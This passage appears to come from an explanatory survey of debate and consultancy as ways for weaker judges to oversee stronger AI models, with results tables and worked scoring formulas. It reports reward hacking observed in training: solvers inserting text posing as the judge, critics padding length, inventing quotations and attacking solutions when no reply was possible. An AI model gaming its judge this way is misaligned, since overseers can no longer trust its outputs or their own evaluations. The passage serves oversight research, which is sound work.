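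The best-known comparison, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Only the AIs could read the story. They argued for three rounds before a judge and could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so neither gave the judge more to read.

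| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the true answer, and the reverse was true for consultants. The debaters' result is better evidence than the accuracy figures that debate favours the truth, because it suggests that pressure to win helps honest debaters most.

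The judges in this experiment lacked only the story, and the checked quotations gave them reliable pieces of it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool that checked quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where an AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

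### A judge who believes everything

Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. On tasks with no hidden text or pictures, it chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second AI argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but this also led them to reject some right ones.

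*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of this problem, in which the AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate and could easily beat a judge who listened carefully to a debate. Yet the judge who always believes the AI provides no oversight and only matches the deference baseline.

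Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference. Researchers run the process twice on each question, once with the AI (the agent) arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record how strongly the judge ends up believing the answer the AI argued for:

agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the AI argues for it)

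If the judge's belief in the true answer is 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and its belief in the false answer is 0.6 when the AI argues for that one, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. The two beliefs can sum to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive score means that an AI trying to persuade the judge does better by arguing for the true answer.

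The next table compares four hypothetical forms of oversight. In the debate, an opponent always argues for the other answer, so the judge hears the same two cases whichever answer the AI defends. A judge who assigns an 80% probability to the true answer must therefore assign 20% to the false one.

| Form of oversight | Belief in the truth when the AI argues for it | Belief in the falsehood when the AI argues for it | Average belief in the truth if the AI is honest 90% of the time | Agent score difference |
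|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the AI | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Debate | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Consultancy | 80% | 60% | 76% | 0.29 |
| No help | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

Always believing the AI gives a judge the best average but the worst agent score difference, because the AI can persuade such a judge of a lie as easily as of the truth. Consultancy is better than no help if the AI is usually honest, but it gives the AI less reason to be honest than it would have if the judge ignored it.

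The objection is less damaging to experiments that assign the AI's side at random, as Khan and colleagues did. If the AI argues for the truth half the time, the average belief in the truth is 50% plus half the gap between the two beliefs. The four rows then average 50%, 80%, 60% and 70%, and rank in the same order as their agent score differences. The objection applies mainly when the AI chooses its own answer, as it does in some studies and in ordinary use.

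### Scores on 100 questions

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and more capable models as the agents. Some agents also had a calculator. The logarithm of a belief of zero is minus infinity, so the researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. With *t* for the belief in the true answer and *f* for the belief in the false one, their formula simplifies:

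−[(t − 1)² + f²] + [t² + (f − 1)²] = 2 × (t − f)

This version runs from −2 to 2, and the example with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.4.

| Form of oversight | Average agent score difference (Brier) |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

An unaided judge's beliefs in the two answers add up to 1, so a score of 1.24 means an average belief of 81% in the true answer. By the same calculation, debates in which both sides spoke at once raised that belief to about 85%. The gain is modest and might be noticeably different with another 100 questions.

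The low score for consultancy is more striking. Consultancy differed from the single argument mainly because the judge could ask questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But some of the gap may come from the wording of the agents' instructions. The consultants were told that their arguments didn't have to be correct and that convincing the judge was the only goal. The other agents were also told to defend their assigned answer whether or not they believed it, but their instructions didn't go as far.

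All the dishonesty in this test was role play, since the researchers told the AI which answer to defend. An AI with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skillfully or more selectively. The scores are also averages, which can hide a bad result on a single question. Suppose one process scores 1.4 on all 100 questions, and another scores 1.5 on 99 of them and −1.5 on the last. The second process has the higher average, 1.47, but on one question an AI does much better by lying. If that question is whether a program contains a security hole, the higher average hardly makes up for the failure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future studies also examine the worst scores.

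### Training with an opponent

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AIs, whereas the experiments so far only asked existing models to argue. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of the training itself, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF except that an AI judge provides the ratings. Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The training worked as follows:

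1. A model solved a competition math problem and showed its reasoning.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, wrote a critique of the solution.
3. A smaller AI judge, which did not change during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one version without a critic and another with the answer key as the reward.

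Without a critic, the reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell. The judge's approval no longer tracked correctness, as happened with human evaluators in the previous section. The model had learned to add text to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

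### Measuring the judge during training

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. In terms of the four outcomes from the first section, it is

(hits × correct approvals − misses × false alarms) ÷ √[(hits + misses) × (hits + false alarms) × (correct approvals + misses) × (correct approvals + false alarms)]

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The overseer in the first section, with 40 hits, 10 misses, 95 false alarms and 855 correct approvals, has a coefficient of about 0.45. A judge who approved 95% of answers at random would be about 90% accurate on the same set but have a coefficient of about 0.

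The coefficient still depends on how common errors are. The same overseer would have a coefficient of 0.70 if half the answers were bad. The coefficient could therefore be misleading during training, when the model's error rate keeps changing. But the changing error rate can't explain why the judge's coefficient kept falling after the model's accuracy had peaked. Errors were becoming more common by then, which would have raised the coefficient slightly if the judge had been as good as before.

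With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher:

- without a critic: 0.7263
- with a critic: 0.7474
- with the answer key as the reward: 0.7730

The paper summarizes this as the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the distance to the best available training a method covers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 = 45%

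The share of the gap recovered sounds large for a gain of 2.1 percentage points, and it is less certain than the gain because it also depends on the ceiling. That ceiling, the answer-key result, comes from a single training run. If its true peak were 0.7585, the lower end of the paper's 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The paper also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes its results look too certain, as the pooled readings did in mammography.

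Comparing peak accuracy may still understate the benefit of debate. The method is for tasks without an answer key, and a developer needs one to know when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model, whereas with a critic they would lose little by stopping late. The steady accuracy is therefore more useful in practice than the extra 2 points.

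The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge rated one solution at a time, because the preferences depended on things other than correctness.

### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer text. Google DeepMind's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a short limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think players will probably exploit the judge unless they are restricted in some way.

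Even with the limits, the critics were not especially honest. Their instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely did, because they received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also nitpicked the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critics invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped make up for the weaker judge.

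The blog post argues that dishonest critiques are acceptable because developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. That makes sense if the goal is a better solver, but it would be a poor reason to show the same critiques to a person who has to decide whether to trust an answer.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment in which the judge got much worse. They trained Qwen models on competition math, with either a small Llama model or a copy of the starting model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose. With the small judge, it ended up higher than after training without a critic but lower than after training with the answer key. But critics learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Some agreed with the solver in their first critique, then attacked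 the same solution in their last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judges, especially the small one, rejected more and more correct answers.

The solver could improve while the judge deteriorated because it learns from the gap between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. If half the solutions are correct, the judge is only 54% accurate. Yet a correct solution is five times as likely to be rewarded, so the solver still learns to be correct, though probably more slowly. The agent score difference measures something close to this gap. This judge would be of little use to someone who needs a reliable verdict on a single answer.

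These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the DeepMind limit, and saw the fastest deterioration with a small judge. DeepMind's critics also took over when they could write at length, and bluffed more when the judge was weak. The starting models differed too, as the one Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems. Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

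It is also unclear how much the critic's own training matters. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting those the judge preferred. Optimizing only the solver against an unchanging critic worked about as well as optimizing both. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, unchanging critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Selecting among a model's existing arguments is weaker optimization than training, which can produce tricks the model would almost never have tried before. An unchanging critic may therefore be enough for selection but not for training. In the experiment by Gould and colleagues, adding rounds of debate helped where the solver had begun to exploit the judge.

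Developers may be able to predict when a critic will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debaters and weaker AI judges on code and logic puzzles, without any training. In three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairs, and the judge wrongly rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them, and debate had no effect. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test in advance.

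### People's beliefs before and after a debate

Apart from the human results of Khan and colleagues, all of these findings concern AI judges and may not hold for people. Few people would be fooled by a solution that pretended to be the judge, and many would be put off by a critique in capital letters. But people get tired, and they may find it harder to check a long derivation. Under the plan described in the DeepMind blog post, AI judges would provide most training rewards, because people can't rate long pieces of work fast enough, and people would mainly design the rules and audit the results. The AI-judge experiments are directly relevant to that plan, but they are weak evidence about whether a debate would help a human overseer.

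*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 507 human decisions in five experiments, although the main comparison uses only 172 of them. Participants answered questions about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers by choosing between two statements. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

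Before showing anyone an argument, the researchers asked a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, dropping some responses at random where necessary. The balance matters because people who start out right can only change away from the truth, and vice versa.

Suppose a debate makes 20% of people change their answer, whether they started out right or wrong. If 90 out of 100 people start out wrong, 18 of them switch to the right answer and 2 of the other 10 switch to the wrong one, so accuracy rises from 10% to 26%. The debate looks helpful even though it doesn't favor the truth. If 50 start out right and 50 wrong, 10 people switch in each direction and accuracy stays at 50%. When beliefs start out evenly split, more people switch toward the truth than away from it only if the process favors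 the truth. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed toward the truth | 19 | 16 |
| Changed away from the truth | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

Consultants changed more minds than debates did, 43% compared with 25%, but nearly equal numbers of people moved toward and away from the correct answer. Consultants also raised confidence the most, without improving accuracy. Consultancy would have looked better than debate in a study that measured only persuasion or confidence.

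In the debate group, 54 of the 92 people started out wrong on the specific question, so if the 23 who changed their answers had been a random selection, about 4 more people would have been right afterward. The actual gain was 15, so most of it probably reflects debate favoring the true answer. The improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028).

Even so, 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements, and its approximate 95% interval of 48% to 68% includes the 50% expected from guessing. The advantage over consultancy is similarly uncertain. Accuracy changed by 18.8 points more with debate, with an approximate interval of 2 to 36 points. The study also had no group that simply answered twice, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them.

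Results were better when the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted each majority as one decision. Accuracy then rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterward. In a separate experiment, discussing the question with others after reading the debate made no difference.

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges, which started out more accurate than the people. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. It also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the AI judges probably had many of the facts already. That would also fit the large gains that Khan and colleagues found with hidden stories.

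Claude Opus 4.5 was not specifically trained to win these debates, so the people in the study didn't face critics like those that learned to bluff in the training experiments. They might have been misled more often if they had.
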